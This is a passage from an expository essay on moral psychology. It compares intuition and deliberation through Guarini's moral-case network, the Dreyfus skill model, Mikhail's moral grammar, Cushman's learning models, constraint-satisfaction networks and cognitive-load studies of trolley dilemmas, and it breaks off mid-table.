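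One of Churchland's arguments against rules is about speed. Brain processes repeat at most about a hundred times a second, and at that rate checking 10,000 rules one by one would take 100 seconds. Successive layers of neurons respond about ten milliseconds apart, so a signal can cross five layers in roughly a twentieth of a second. This is a strong argument against the idea that people consult rules serially in the middle of a basketball game or a quarrel, but not against rules that operate in parallel. The unit that detects pleasure in harm is in effect a rule, and a brain could apply thousands of such rules at once.

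Churchland also points out that chimpanzees punish juveniles for stealing food, though they have no language to state a rule in. A relative of his, Aunt Betty, lost all use of language after a stroke but remained trustworthy, comforted upset children and shared out pastries fairly. A congressman who defended the public display of the Ten Commandments could name only three of them on television. The congressman's lapse proves little, because people speak grammatically without being able to list the rules of grammar. Aunt Betty is better evidence, but she had already spent a lifetime among people who explained and argued about right and wrong. Her case suggests that a person can exercise moral skill without language, but it leaves open whether she could have acquired it that way.

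### A network that judges killings

In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) describes a network that learned to classify moral cases. In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Most cases also include motives such as revenge, consequences such as saving many innocent lives, or both. The network has 8 input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit, which should give 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. It takes in a case one phrase at a time. Another 24 units store the hidden units' previous values, so the network can combine each phrase with the earlier ones. It therefore processes a case serially, although its units operate in parallel at each step.

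Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. It learned much faster when he gave it a verdict on the case so far after each phrase, and some networks could learn only this way. In the hidden layer, permissible and impermissible cases ended up in clearly separate regions. The network also generalised, classifying "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible though no training case consisted of that statement alone.

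The most interesting results concern Thomson's violinist, a famous case in the abortion debate. You wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a sick violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson compared this to pregnancy after rape. Guarini trained the network to permit letting someone die to escape an imposed burden, but to forbid killing to escape one. It did so in all 33 test cases of each kind. When Jill killed Jack to escape nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy, the network answered "impermissible", but the case lay closer to the permissible cases in the hidden layer. Guarini thinks that the freedom Jill gained outweighed the killing in the first set of connections, and that the second set reversed this. A person in a similar state might condemn abortion after rape but feel the force of Thomson's comparison, and so be open to changing her mind.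 Guarini accepts that the hidden-layer result depends on how we measure distance between cases.

The network does not support particularism in the way Dancy hoped. Killing and revenge consistently pushed a case towards "impermissible", while self-defence and the relief of suffering pushed it towards "permissible". Guarini reads these tendencies as principles the network follows implicitly. He adds that if features had no usual direction, as extreme particularists think, old cases would not help with new ones, and a learner would have to store every verdict separately. His earlier *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* raises similar doubts. Dancy's moderate version avoids this objection because it allows features to have default directions, which can carry over from one case to the next.

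Guarini also argues that a reason can survive in cases where it seems to have vanished. If a group trapped in a cave can escape only by killing a man stuck in its mouth, even someone who approves of killing him will probably find it more like seriously wounding him than like asking him to move over. This resemblance would be puzzling if killing had stopped counting against the act, so it is more natural to say that killing still counts against it but is outweighed by the lives saved. This explanation works for the cave but not for pleasure in harm, where the pleasure makes matters worse. Guarini's principles also require the features that count for or against an act to be separate from the conditions that switch other features on or off, but harm plays both roles in the pleasure example.

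He calls the network "crude, simplistic, toy-like", and it cannot give reasons for its answers. It also leaves out what McDowell considers most important. A person has to see the revenge in what Jill does, whereas someone had already decided that she acted "out of revenge" before the network received the phrase. The network learned whichever verdicts Guarini chose to teach it.

### From novice to expert

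The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, gave the best-known account of how people acquire this sort of skill. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they described five stages, which they illustrated with driving:

1. A novice follows rules about features that anyone could pick out, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
2. An advanced beginner also uses signs that she has learned to recognise from examples, such as the sound of a straining engine.
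3. A competent driver chooses a goal, such as arriving quickly, and lets it determine which features matter.
4. A proficient driver sees at once that she is taking a wet bend too fast, then decides whether to brake or just ease off.
5. An expert's foot comes off the accelerator without her having compared the options.

In Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's five-stage model of skill, a driver at the fourth stage sees what matters without working it out but still has to reason about what to do. By the fifth stage she sees what to do as well. In a 1990 essay, the brothers applied the stages to ethics. A child may begin with a rule against lying, find that the truth sometimes hurts people, qualify the rule, and eventually respond to each situation without consulting it. The brothers criticised Kohlberg for placing people who reason from principles at the top of his scale of moral development, since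 they thought experts fall back on principles mainly when intuition fails.

Most of their evidence is descriptions of skilled people at work, but they ran one experiment that bears on serial reasoning. Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The adding should have kept his step-by-step thinking busy, so his moves probably came mostly from recognising positions. But this was one player in very fast games, and grandmasters do calculate when they have more time.

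The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* suggests that practice makes often-repeated moral calculations automatic, as it did searching for letters. Alfano, Skorburg and Karns, in *Moral thinking, more and less quickly*, trace a similar idea to Aristotle, who held that slow thinking shapes the habits that later let a person act fast. They also propose ways to measure the result. A person who is more attuned to a friend's wellbeing should notice signs of trouble sooner and more reliably, and be quicker to help. These predictions are useful but would not distinguish virtue from favouritism, since Ruth is probably quicker to notice Tom's troubles than those of employees she never liked.

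### The case against explaining yourself

*Limits to Legibility* (Kulveit, 2022) presented a version of this view on LessWrong, an online forum for people who want to reason better. Many members encourage one another to set out their reasoning so that others can check it, and Kulveit argued that this has drawbacks. His main comparison is with AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo searched through possible sequences of moves, which anyone can follow, but it also used a neural network to judge how promising a position was. The network learned this judgement from a huge number of games, and nobody could explain it by listing them.

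Kulveit thinks people are similar. Like Haidt, he separates the hidden process that reaches conclusions from the one that justifies them, but he has a more favourable view of intuition. The hidden process may track reality well even if the stated argument for its conclusion is worthless, so a person who keeps condemning an act after losing every reason for doing so may still be right.

Kulveit lists three dangers in demanding explanations. People will invent more explanations. They will also make worse decisions, as a Go grandmaster would if he played only the moves he could best justify. And they may abandon a sound intuition because somebody has refuted a poor argument for it. Kulveit still thinks that society as a whole would gain from more transparent reasoning. When people rely on intuition, he wants them to say what experience it rests on.

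None of this is specifically about morality. Kulveit makes the moral claim in his later review of the post, where he complains about attempts to replace "illegible S1 boxes able to represent human values such as 'caring'". "S1" is short for System 1, a common label for intuition. He was writing about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the best ways of doing good. He thought that replacing intuitions with verbal moral reasoning was perhaps the most common cause of the movement's mistakes, partly because verbal ideas can spread for reasons other than their merit. One reader connected this with the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's work on value capture, in which people let a simple measure replace a richer value, as when a teacher comes to care about test scores instead of learning.

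Readers sometimes take the argument further and say that explicit reasoning cannot represent human values at all. Kulveit's words imply something close to this but do not say it. The idea is plausible if representing a value means reproducing everything that a trained intuition responds to. Reading out the 327,680 weights of Churchland's face network, at one a second, would take nearly four days, and the listener would be no better at recognising a happy face. But words can direct people to a value without containing it, so an argument can use intuitions without replacing them. If a colleague tells Ruth to think about how the new employer would feel, the sentence conveys very little information, yet it may engage all her concern for him.

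The comparison with AlphaGo is also flattering to moral intuition, as a commenter on *Limits to Legibility* pointed out about a different kind of intuition. Go grandmasters have won a great many games, so we can check their claims to expertise, and they have had many chances to improve. The commenter was thinking of intuitions about the risks of AI, but moral intuitions are at least as hard to check. Ruth may write references for thirty years and never learn which of them misled anyone, and the reliability of an expert's intuition depends heavily on feedback.

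### Checking what someone sees

If a skill can't be put into words, other people can't easily check it. Suppose Ruth refuses to write Tom a misleading reference, then writes an equally misleading one for someone else whom the firm dismissed for theft. When asked why, she says the two cases looked different to her. If she had stated a rule, a colleague could show that she had broken it.

*To Be Particular About Morality*, another online post, presents this as a dialogue between someone who builds general principles and someone who keeps her particular intuitions. She would divert the trolley in Switch but would not push the man in Footbridge. He objects that tomorrow she might care less about the man and decide to push him to save only three people. She replies that she would then push him tomorrow, but she won't today. She can say this because the post assumes there are no moral truths. McDowell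 and Dancy can't give the same reply, because they think people perceive something that is really there. On their view, if Ruth's verdict changes overnight and the facts do not, she must have misperceived them at least once.

McDowell answers the worry about auditing by saying that people can argue without rules. Someone who says "Don't you see?" can go on to describe the case in a way that may persuade the listener. Haidt would say this works by triggering a new intuition, but McDowell counts it as an appeal to reason, although it doesn't prove anything. Churchland thinks most moral arguments work like this. In the abortion debate, one side cites a right to life and the other a right to control one's own body, but they end up disputing whether an early fetus is more like a cluster of cells or a defenceless person.

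Guarini offers a firmer check. Anyone who accepts that two cases are morally similar should either treat them alike or name a difference that matters. We don't need a complete moral code to apply this check, because it concerns only two cases at a time. If Ruth admitted that the two employees' cases were alike, she would have to treat the employees alike or name such a difference. If she simply denied it, her colleague would have to go back to describing the cases.

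Prejudice is a more serious problem, because people acquire it in the same way as virtue. Aristotle observed that playing the lyre produces both good and bad lyre players. A manager who has spent twenty years among colleagues who distrust people from a certain part of town may look at an applicant from there and simply see someone dishonest. It will feel to her like experience, and she can say "You simply aren't seeing it" with as much conviction as a virtuous person. McDowell can reply that only a reliable sensitivity counts as virtue, so hers does not. That is true by definition, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether her sensitivity is reliable.

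Aristotle advised us to learn which way we tend to go wrong and lean the other way, as people do when they straighten a bent stick. Ruth, who knows her own weakness, can be suspicious of any inclination to help Tom. But the manager, who most needs correcting, doesn't know that she is prejudiced. A rule that hides addresses would protect applicants from her prejudice. It is cruder than the judgement of a wise manager, who might have a good use for an address, but it works even if the manager isn't wise.

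### What rules do for a network

The philosopher Andy Clark largely agrees with Churchland about how the brain works, but in essays from the 1990s onwards he argued that Churchland underrates language and stated rules. In his view, they are poor summaries of what a skilled person knows, but their main use is to help people acquire the skill and exercise it together.

Labels and simple rules direct a learner's attention. A child who hears taking the banana called "stealing", and later hears the same word about a borrowed toy that was never returned, has a reason to look for what the two have in common. Without the word she might never have compared them. Guarini's network had no language, but it also learned better when it was given verdicts along the way than when it was given only one at the end.

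Symbols can also weaken an immediate reaction. Clark illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologist Sarah Boysen, in which a chimpanzee pointed to one of two dishes of sweets and the experimenter gave that dish to another animal. The chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger amount and losing it. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, which these chimpanzees had learned to read, they pointed to the smaller number and got the larger reward. They could tell from the numerals how many sweets there were without being tempted as they were by the sweets themselves. Stating a moral problem in words may give a person some of the same distance from it.

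Cooperation depends on stated rules even more. Two people may have learned what counts as honest from very different examples, and neither can inspect the other's intuitions. If they put a rule into words, they can find where they disagree, negotiate, and then rely on each other. Suppose Ruth's firm tells its supervisors to confirm only the dates of employment. The rule leaves out nearly everything a perceptive supervisor would notice about Tom. But once other employers know the rule, the firm's letters can no longer mislead them, and no supervisor could achieve that by judging each case well.

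## Views that reject the two-way split

Haidt, Greene and Aristotle's followers disagree about how far to trust intuition, but they all treat it as different from step-by-step reasoning. Other researchers think this division is mistaken. They argue that intuition can follow rules, that it can learn, that it may be the same process as deliberation, or that it can produce both verdicts a person hesitates between.

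### Rules that people follow without knowing it

Any English speaker can hear that "the dog old barked" is wrong, though many could not state the rule it breaks. The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded that speakers apply a grammar they are not aware of, and that children are born with its most general principles. In *Universal moral grammar* (Mikhail, 2007), the legal scholar John Mikhail proposes that people judge acts in much the same way. Slides by Mikhail (2023) illustrate the analogy with two matching diagrams, one showing a linguistic grammar that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and the other a moral grammar that classifies acts as permissible or impermissible. The psychologist Marc Hauser brought the idea to a wider audience in his book *Moral Minds* (2006).

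Mikhail thinks people solve trolley problems with two legal rules that they know without realising it. One forbids intentional battery, which roughly means deliberately making harmful contact with someone who has not agreed to it. The other is the doctrine of double effect, which in Mikhail's version permits an otherwise forbidden act if four conditions hold:

1. The agent does not directly intend the forbidden act itself.
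2. She directly intends the good effects but not the bad ones.
3. The good effects outweigh the bad ones.
4. No morally better alternative is available.

In Switch, the agent wants to turn the trolley away from the five. The trolley then hits the man on the side track, but her plan would work just as well without him, so all four conditions hold. In Footbridge, her plan works only if the trolley hits the man, so she intends the battery and the first two conditions fail.

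Before it can apply these rules, a mind must work out what the agent does, what her act causes and which of the effects are part of her plan. The order of these steps matters, as it does in Ruth's six lines. Yet people judge these cases quickly and often can't say why the cases differ. If Mikhail is right, an intuition may result from a chain of steps that the person never notices.

Mikhail also explains Greene's early findings differently. Greene's first brain-imaging experiment included 25 "personal" dilemmas, which Greene thought provoked strong emotion because the harm was up close. In *Any Animal Whatever*, Mikhail points out that 22 of them describe what a lawyer would recognise as battery or murder, two describe rape or sexual battery, and one describes a negligent failure to rescue someone. People in the scanner may have been reacting to serious crimes, whether or not the harm was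 up close.

Hauser and Mikhail tested double effect with a pair of cases in which the agent touches no one. In Loop, the side track curves back to the main line, so the trolley would still reach the five if a large man on the side track did not stop it. Man-in-Front is the same except that a boulder behind the man would stop the trolley anyway. The agent therefore uses the man to stop the trolley in Loop, while his death in Man-in-Front is a side effect. Mikhail found that 48% of people permitted the diversion in Loop and 62% in Man-in-Front, and Hauser's team found 56% and 72%. But two later studies found no difference, with 89% of people permitting the diversion in both cases in one study and 77% in the other.

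*The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) combined 101 effects from studies with 24,058 participants. People judged harm more severely when it was a means than when it was a side effect, and the difference was much larger when the harm used as a means involved personal contact, such as pushing. Among studies with yes-or-no answers, the odds of accepting the harm as a side effect were about seven times the odds of accepting it as a means with contact. (The paper prints a figure of 19, but its confidence interval and test statistic fit seven.) Without contact, the odds were about twice as high. So if half of people accepted a harm as a means, we would expect about 88% to accept it as a side effect in studies with contact, and about 69% in studies without.

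Feltz and May offer several interpretations of this. Greene can say that people have no separate rule about means, only an alarm that reacts to typical violence, in which contact and intent usually go together. A defender of the rule can say that contact only helps people notice that the agent is using someone, as opening your eyes helps you see that a tomato is red without being a reason to call it red. Or people may care about the combination of contact and use. Feltz and May doubt Greene's interpretation because a small effect remains without contact and people also draw the distinction in cases without violence. For example, many people object to using one person's rare book to divert a spill of bleach from five others, but not to diverting the bleach onto the one book.

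However, the defender's reading fits poorly with the comparison to language, because English speakers don't need anything like a shove to notice that a sentence is ungrammatical. The evidence supports a modest role for double effect in ordinary judgement, not the role it would have in a strict grammar.

The more general claim that minds can apply rules without awareness doesn't depend on double effect. If it is true, a mental process can go through steps without the person being aware of them, as in Shiffrin and Schneider's "veiled" processes. Ruth's reluctance might come from a rule against misleading people that she isn't aware of, in which case her line 4 would be a fairly accurate report of how she judged. She would still need explicit reasoning to examine the rule or explain it to Tom.

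### Intuitions that learn

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks intuition deserves more credit than Greene gave it when he compared many moral intuitions to a well-fed rat's habit of pressing a lever for food. In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) draws on research suggesting that feelings come from a flexible learning system, and objects to the idea that they are automatic responses triggered by a situation. On this view, Ruth's reluctance may reflect much of what she has learned about references, friends and people who write breezy messages, and her intuition can improve as she learns more.

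How far an intuition can adapt depends on what the mind has stored. Cushman (2013) distinguishes two ways of learning, which researchers first described for machines. A "model-free" learner stores a value for each action in each kind of situation and adjusts it according to what happens. Suppose that a child pushes other children in the playground, and that the tears and the telling-off are worth −10 each time. After each push, the value of pushing moves 30% of the way towards the latest result:

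new value = old value + 0.3 × (result − old value)

The value starts at 0 and falls to −3 after one push, −5.1 after two and about −6.6 after three. The child needn't remember any of these occasions, because the latest number summarises them. The negative value also spreads to earlier actions. If raising a fist leads to a push, it acquires some of the push's value, about −2 after the first time, even if nobody has ever punished the child for raising a fist.

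A "model-based" learner stores a picture of what causes what and uses it to look ahead. If each death counts as −1, refusing to push in Footbridge leads to −5 and pushing leads to −1, so pushing is better by 4. If the story changes so that only one person is on the track, both options lead to −1 and the advantage disappears at once. The stored value of pushing is −6.6 in both stories.

Looking ahead is flexible but takes a lot of computation. In Cushman's example, a learner finds its way across a grid and can move in up to four directions from each square. With four choices each time, there are 4,096 possible routes of six moves, whereas a model-free learner only has to compare four stored numbers before each move.

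Cushman thinks the difference explains several features of trolley verdicts. Pushing people usually ends badly, so pushing has a bad stored value, while flipping a switch does not. People can also learn to value a goal, and "harm a person" has a much worse history as a goal than "divert a train". The agent in Footbridge has to adopt the goal of harming the man, but the agent in Switch does not. This would explain why people distinguish means from side effects, without assuming that they follow a rule. People may condemn harmful acts more than harmful omissions because the model-free system mainly attaches values to actions, and an omission gives it little to attach a value to.

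The best evidence for stored values comes from studies of pretend violence. Cushman and his colleagues asked people to do harmless things that looked violent, such as hitting a plastic pipe under someone's trouser leg with a hammer. Their blood vessels constricted more than those of people who only watched, or who made similar movements that did not look harmful. This constriction is a sign of aversion. The people performing the acts knew that nobody would get hurt, and if they had been imagining an injury, the people watching should have imagined it too. They seem to have been averse to performing the act itself. In another study, people who said they would be more upset by stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife gave fewer utilitarian verdicts, even when the two tasks were two years apart. How upset they said they would be at seeing a footballer break his leg predicted their verdicts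 weakly or not at all.

However, a negative stored value is not enough for a moral judgement. A child who burns her hand learns to avoid the stove without thinking that touching it is wrong, so something else must turn some aversions into condemnation. There is also little direct evidence that people with different histories of reward and punishment judge differently. Support could come from testing Cushman's unusual prediction that people will think it worse to push someone with their hands than with their buttocks, because hands are the usual way to hurt people.

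Cushman's distinction partly matches the one between parallel and serial processing, since looking up a value is quick and comparing many possible futures takes work. But the two systems depend on each other. People who have never pushed anyone off a bridge can still acquire an aversion to it from films or advice, which train their habits through their understanding of cause and effect. Conversely, Cushman cites evidence that model-free learning helps determine which thoughts enter working memory. Ruth may therefore think through her argument one line at a time while habit influences which line comes to mind next.

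Railton's claim goes further, because a flexible feeling could respond to likely consequences without deliberation. Greene answers that some intuitions, including those that feel like duty, may only reflect the limits of what feelings can learn. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* accepts that sophisticated learning produces our intuitions but argues that philosophers still need to give reasons for trusting them. This is a fair demand, because a good learner can draw the wrong lesson from a bad set of experiences. Still, if Railton is right, we can't assume that someone who judges by feeling has ignored the consequences.

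### One network for both

A more radical possibility is that people don't switch to a different process when they deliberate. Some psychologists model decisions as parallel constraint satisfaction, using networks in which each option and each reason is a node with a level of activation. Unlike the face network that Churchland describes, these networks send signals in both directions. Reasons excite the options they favour and inhibit the others, while options inhibit each other and also act on the reasons. All the nodes update at once, repeatedly, until the network settles.

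Every round uses the same rule:

new activation = 0.9 × old activation + input × room

Multiplying by 0.9 makes activation decay by 10% a round. A node's input is the weighted sum of its neighbours' activations. The room is how far the node can move before it reaches its limit of 1 or −1. It equals 1 minus the old activation if the input is positive, and the old activation plus 1 if negative.

A small network for Footbridge, with invented weights, has two options, "push" and "refuse", and two reasons, "five lives" and "attack on the man". A source node with a constant activation of 1 connects to "five lives" with a weight of 0.2 and to "attack on the man" with a weight of 0.3. Each reason connects to the option it favours with a weight of 0.1 and to the other with a weight of −0.1. The two options inhibit each other with a weight of −0.2.

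| Node | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five lives | 0 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Attack on the man | 0 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Push | 0 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.62 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.62 |

In the first round, only the reasons receive input, because the options' neighbours all start at 0. In the second, "five lives" keeps 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18 and gains 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, for a total of 0.34. "Refuse" receives 0.1 × 0.30 from the attack and −0.1 × 0.20 from the five lives, a total of 0.01. This gives "refuse" a tiny lead, which grows because each option suppresses the other.

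The lead then changes the strength of the reasons. If the options did not affect the reasons, "five lives" would settle at 0.67 and "attack on the man" at 0.75, nearly a tie. Because they do, "five lives" rises to about 0.62 by the eleventh round and then falls to 0.43 as "refuse" pulls ahead, while "attack on the man" ends at 0.81. Someone whose mind worked like this would come to feel that the case was fairly clear, because the losing reason had come to seem less important.

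A strong first impression can reverse the result. If the same network starts with "push" at 0.6 and "refuse" at −0.6, it stays with "push", and "five lives" becomes the stronger reason. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, regard this search for coherence as adaptive but prone to bias when the network gives some element too much weight. They use it to explain the halo effect, motivated reasoning and several other biases.

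The psychologists Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell applied the idea to morality in 2016 under the name deontological coherence. They think people reason mainly from rights and duties, and that people's factual beliefs and commitment to principles shift until they fit the verdict. This would explain why, in the study Greene cited, the order in which philosophers judged trolley cases affected their view of double effect. It would also make reasoning harder to distinguish from rationalisation, since a reason could help produce a verdict that then strengthens the reason.

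Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, tested whether people still behave like such a network when they deliberate. They analysed 60 choices between two stocks from each of 128 people. For each choice, participants saw four experts' predictions of whether each stock would do well, along with how often each expert had been right before. One group was told to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other to decide consciously and take their time. The deliberating group took longer (9.2 seconds on average against 5.6) and slightly more often chose the stock that the evidence favoured (91% against 87%).

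Forst and Glöckner compared each person's choices, decision times and confidence with the predictions of a parallel network and of three step-by-step methods, such as following the most accurate expert. The network fitted best for 59% of people, including 63% of the intuitive group and 54% of the deliberating group, a difference that could be due to chance. People also decided faster when the experts agreed, even though there were always four experts to consider. This is hard to explain if people were adding up the predictions one at a time.

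But the task didn't require an argument, because everything people needed was on the screen and they never had to use one conclusion to reach the next. Telling people to take their time also needn't make them reason step by step. Forst and Glöckner accept that other tasks may involve different processes. Their result is good evidence that slow, conscious decisions can come from parallel weighing, but much weaker evidence about how people reason through arguments like Ruth's.

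An argument also differs from a network in a way this experiment couldn't test. In Ruth's argument, support runs one way, from lines 1 and 2 to line 3 and on to the conclusion, whereas in the network a conclusion can strengthen the reasons behind it. If Tom refuted line 2, someone who sought only coherence might go on believing line 3 because line 6 still felt right. Checking the lines one at a time is a way to notice this. So even if one network does all the weighing, explicit steps can control what goes into it and stop a verdict from supporting itself.

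### Two intuitions in conflict

The psychologist Wim De Neys begins with a problem for the default-interventionist model, in which deliberation follows intuition. If only deliberation can produce the utilitarian verdict in Footbridge, someone who feels that pushing is wrong has no competing verdict in mind, so it isn't clear what would prompt her to deliberate. Deliberating all the time would solve this but would waste the effort that intuition saves.

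De Neys proposes a hybrid model in which intuition can supply both verdicts. Most adults have compared numbers so often that they know five is more than one without working it out, so the thought of saving more people can come to mind as quickly as the horror of pushing. Each intuition has a strength, and the mind monitors how uncertain it is between them. In a simple version, the uncertainty is 1 minus the difference between the strengths, and deliberation starts when the uncertainty passes a threshold.

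Suppose the threshold is 0.7. If refusing has a strength of 0.9 and pushing has 0.3, the uncertainty is 0.4, and the person refuses without deliberating. If the strengths are 0.8 and 0.7, the uncertainty is 0.9, and she starts to deliberate. She continues until the uncertainty falls below the threshold, for example because a further reason against pushing lowers the strength of pushing to 0.4. She may also end up finding better reasons for the verdict she already favoured. De Neys based the model largely on experiments in which people answer quickly and then again after thinking.

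Christensen and Gomila (2026), in *Rethinking Moral Judgment*, also think that conflict starts moral reasoning. They open with a German police case from 2002, in which a kidnapper refused to say where he had hidden an eleven-year-old boy. After long deliberation, a senior officer ordered a subordinate to threaten the kidnapper with torture. The kidnapper gave in, but the boy was already dead, and a court found both officers guilty. The senior officer had hesitated between saving a child and obeying the ban on torture, and people can feel strongly about either.

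Christensen and Gomila's main evidence comes from a revised set of Greene's dilemmas. They controlled whether the harm was personal, intended and avoidable, and whether the agent benefited. People rated each act from 1 ("I don't do it") to 7 ("I do it"). Greene had found that in personal dilemmas people took longer to accept the harm than to refuse it. Christensen and Gomila instead found that people were equally quick when they clearly refused and when they clearly accepted, and slow when they gave ratings near 4, whether or not the harm was personal.

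This result fits De Neys's model and the constraint-satisfaction network, since both take longer when the options are closely matched. It also counts against using speed to tell a utilitarian verdict from a deontological one. But it doesn't rule out that some people reasoned their way to a utilitarian verdict in harder cases, even if accepting the harm may need little thought when the case for it is clear. The experiment measured how long people took, and Townsend's work shows that a slow answer is weak evidence about how anyone reached it.

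Christensen and Gomila also reject the split between emotion and reason. More upsetting dilemmas produced more deontological verdicts, but personal and impersonal dilemmas were about equally upsetting. In a separate experiment by Ugazio and colleagues, people made to feel disgust refused the harm more often, while people made to feel anger accepted it more often. Disgust tends to make people withdraw and anger to make them act, so emotion can support either verdict.

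Christensen and Gomila are less convincing when they argue that a single process is enough. In a well-known experiment, people memorising seven digits tended to choose chocolate cake, while people memorising two tended to choose fruit salad. The usual explanation is that the longer number used up the capacity for self-control. Christensen and Gomila suggest instead that harder mental work made the body seek sugar. Remembering five more digits for a short time is unlikely to make anyone much hungrier, and even if it did, the explanation would not cover arguments.

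They propose a continuum instead of two processes, running from quick evaluation to slower judgement in difficult situations. Even if conflict varies by degree, the method of reasoning can still change. On De Neys's model, Ruth may begin her six lines because her intuitions about loyalty and honesty are almost equally strong, but she will still have to work through the lines in order. Her verdict won't show whether she did so, since a yes or a no could come as easily from a strong intuition as from an argument.

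## Whether time to deliberate changes moral verdicts

If Greene is right that utilitarian verdicts come mainly from conscious reasoning, interfering with reasoning should make those verdicts rarer, or at least slower, without affecting deontological ones. Haidt would expect interference to impair people's justifications but not change their verdicts. De Neys thinks intuition can produce both kinds of verdict, so he would expect the effect to depend on how strong each intuition is.

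The four standard ways to test whether deliberation changes moral verdicts are to impose cognitive load on participants, tire them out beforehand, tell them either to think carefully or to trust their gut, and make them either answer quickly or wait before answering. These methods affect deliberation in general, not step-by-step argument in particular.

### Brain scans and slow approvals

*An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene et al., 2001) describes two experiments. In each, nine people judged 60 dilemmas while their brains were scanned. The "personal" dilemmas included Footbridge and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The "impersonal" ones included Switch and keeping the money from a lost wallet. Others had nothing to do with morality, such as whether to take a bus or a train. Participants answered "appropriate" or "inappropriate".

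Greene's team found that personal dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, produced more activity in brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in some areas linked to working memory. In their second experiment, people took longer to call a personal harm appropriate than to call it inappropriate, but there was no significant difference in the other dilemmas. Greene compared this to the Stroop task, in which people struggle to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green. He thought that people who approved of pushing the man had to go against a strong feeling.

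These scans compared kinds of dilemma. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) point out in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that they didn't show that people who approved of a harm used different parts of the brain from people who refused. In 2004 Greene's team compared verdicts on difficult personal dilemmas, and found more activity in a region linked to abstract reasoning and control when people approved of the harm. But that region is active in many kinds of task, so its activity is weak evidence that people were comparing numbers of lives.

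Studies of brain damage provide more direct evidence about emotion. Koenigs and colleagues tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area important for emotion, and found that they accepted harm in difficult personal dilemmas, such as pushing a man to his death to save others, more often than other people did. This suggests that feelings hold people back from approving of the push. It doesn't show that reasoning leads people to approve, because someone who feels less horror may do so without thinking any harder.

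In 2009 McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the response times and found that a few dilemmas, in which almost nobody approved of the harm, had made approvals look slower. For example, a study might use five hard dilemmas, in which half of people approve and every answer takes 6 seconds, and five easy ones, in which everyone answers "inappropriate" in 3.5 seconds. "Appropriate" then takes 6 seconds on average, because people only give that answer to hard dilemmas. "Inappropriate" takes about 4.3 seconds on average, because two-thirds of those answers are to easy dilemmas. Approving looks 1.7 seconds slower even though it is no slower in any single dilemma.

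Greene replied that his critics had confused his theory with the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas, and that the theory doesn't depend on that distinction. *In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* explains that he also cited later evidence that doesn't rely on the distinction. His reply is fair, but he gives up the response times as evidence, so the later experiments matter more.

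### Searching for the number 5

Brain scans can show that reasoning and a verdict occur together, but testing whether the reasoning affects the verdict requires interfering with the reasoning. Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008) did this in *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, which gave 82 people a set of difficult personal dilemmas. In one, enemy soldiers will find a group of hidden people unless a mother smothers her crying baby. If the soldiers find them, the baby will die anyway. In the load condition, a stream of digits moved across the screen below the text, and participants pressed a key whenever they saw a 5.

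Cognitive load slowed utilitarian verdicts by about three-quarters of a second, but it didn't slow deontological verdicts or make utilitarian ones rarer. Greene and his colleagues suggested that people had been determined to "push through" the load. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* objects that this makes sense only if people knew in advance that they wanted to reach a utilitarian verdict. The objection is too strong, since a person can be determined to finish thinking without knowing what she will conclude. But if people were pushing through in that way, load should also have slowed those who thought the matter through and decided against the harm. Greene would have to say that few people who refuse have thought it through, though Ruth's six lines show that careful reasoning can end in a refusal.

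Looking at a stream of digits may also have made people recheck how many lives were at stake, since utilitarian verdicts often depend on numbers. Later experimenters avoided this by using patterns of dots.

Another result fits Greene's theory less well. Without cognitive load, people who seldom gave utilitarian verdicts took longer to reach them than deontological ones, but other people did not. Greene and his colleagues proposed an additional process that lets these other people reach utilitarian verdicts quickly. If such a process exists, some utilitarian verdicts may be intuitive.

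### Refusing with doubts

The psychologists Michał Białek and Wim De Neys asked whether people who refuse to sacrifice one person to save several have noticed the case for doing so. According to the default-interventionist model, someone who refuses straight away should feel no conflict.

To test whether people who refuse to sacrifice someone have considered the numbers, Białek and De Neys wrote two versions of each dilemma. In the conflict version, people could sacrifice one person to save five. In the no-conflict version, they could sacrifice five to save one, which is wrong whether they care about the numbers or about not killing. A person who refuses without considering the numbers should be equally confident in both versions. In an earlier experiment, people who refused were slower and less confident in the conflict version. In 2017, Białek and De Neys added cognitive load to see whether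 deliberation caused this doubt.

Białek and De Neys recruited 261 people online for their first experiment. Participants read the background to a dilemma and then saw a grid of 16 squares, which showed five scattered dots for two seconds under high load or four dots in a line for one second under low load. They learned what choice they faced only after seeing the dots, so they couldn't begin deliberating before the load started. They then said whether they would make the sacrifice, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and picked out the dot pattern they had seen from four options. Białek and De Neys excluded people who remembered the dots poorly, since they might have been ignoring the task, and analysed the remaining 191.

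They then ran two more experiments in which they asked people whether the sacrifice was morally acceptable. In the last one, they asked people to rate how difficult the decision was and how conflicted they felt, instead of how confident they were.

| Question | Accepted, conflict | Accepted, no conflict | Effect of load on accepting in conflict cases | Doubt among those who refused |
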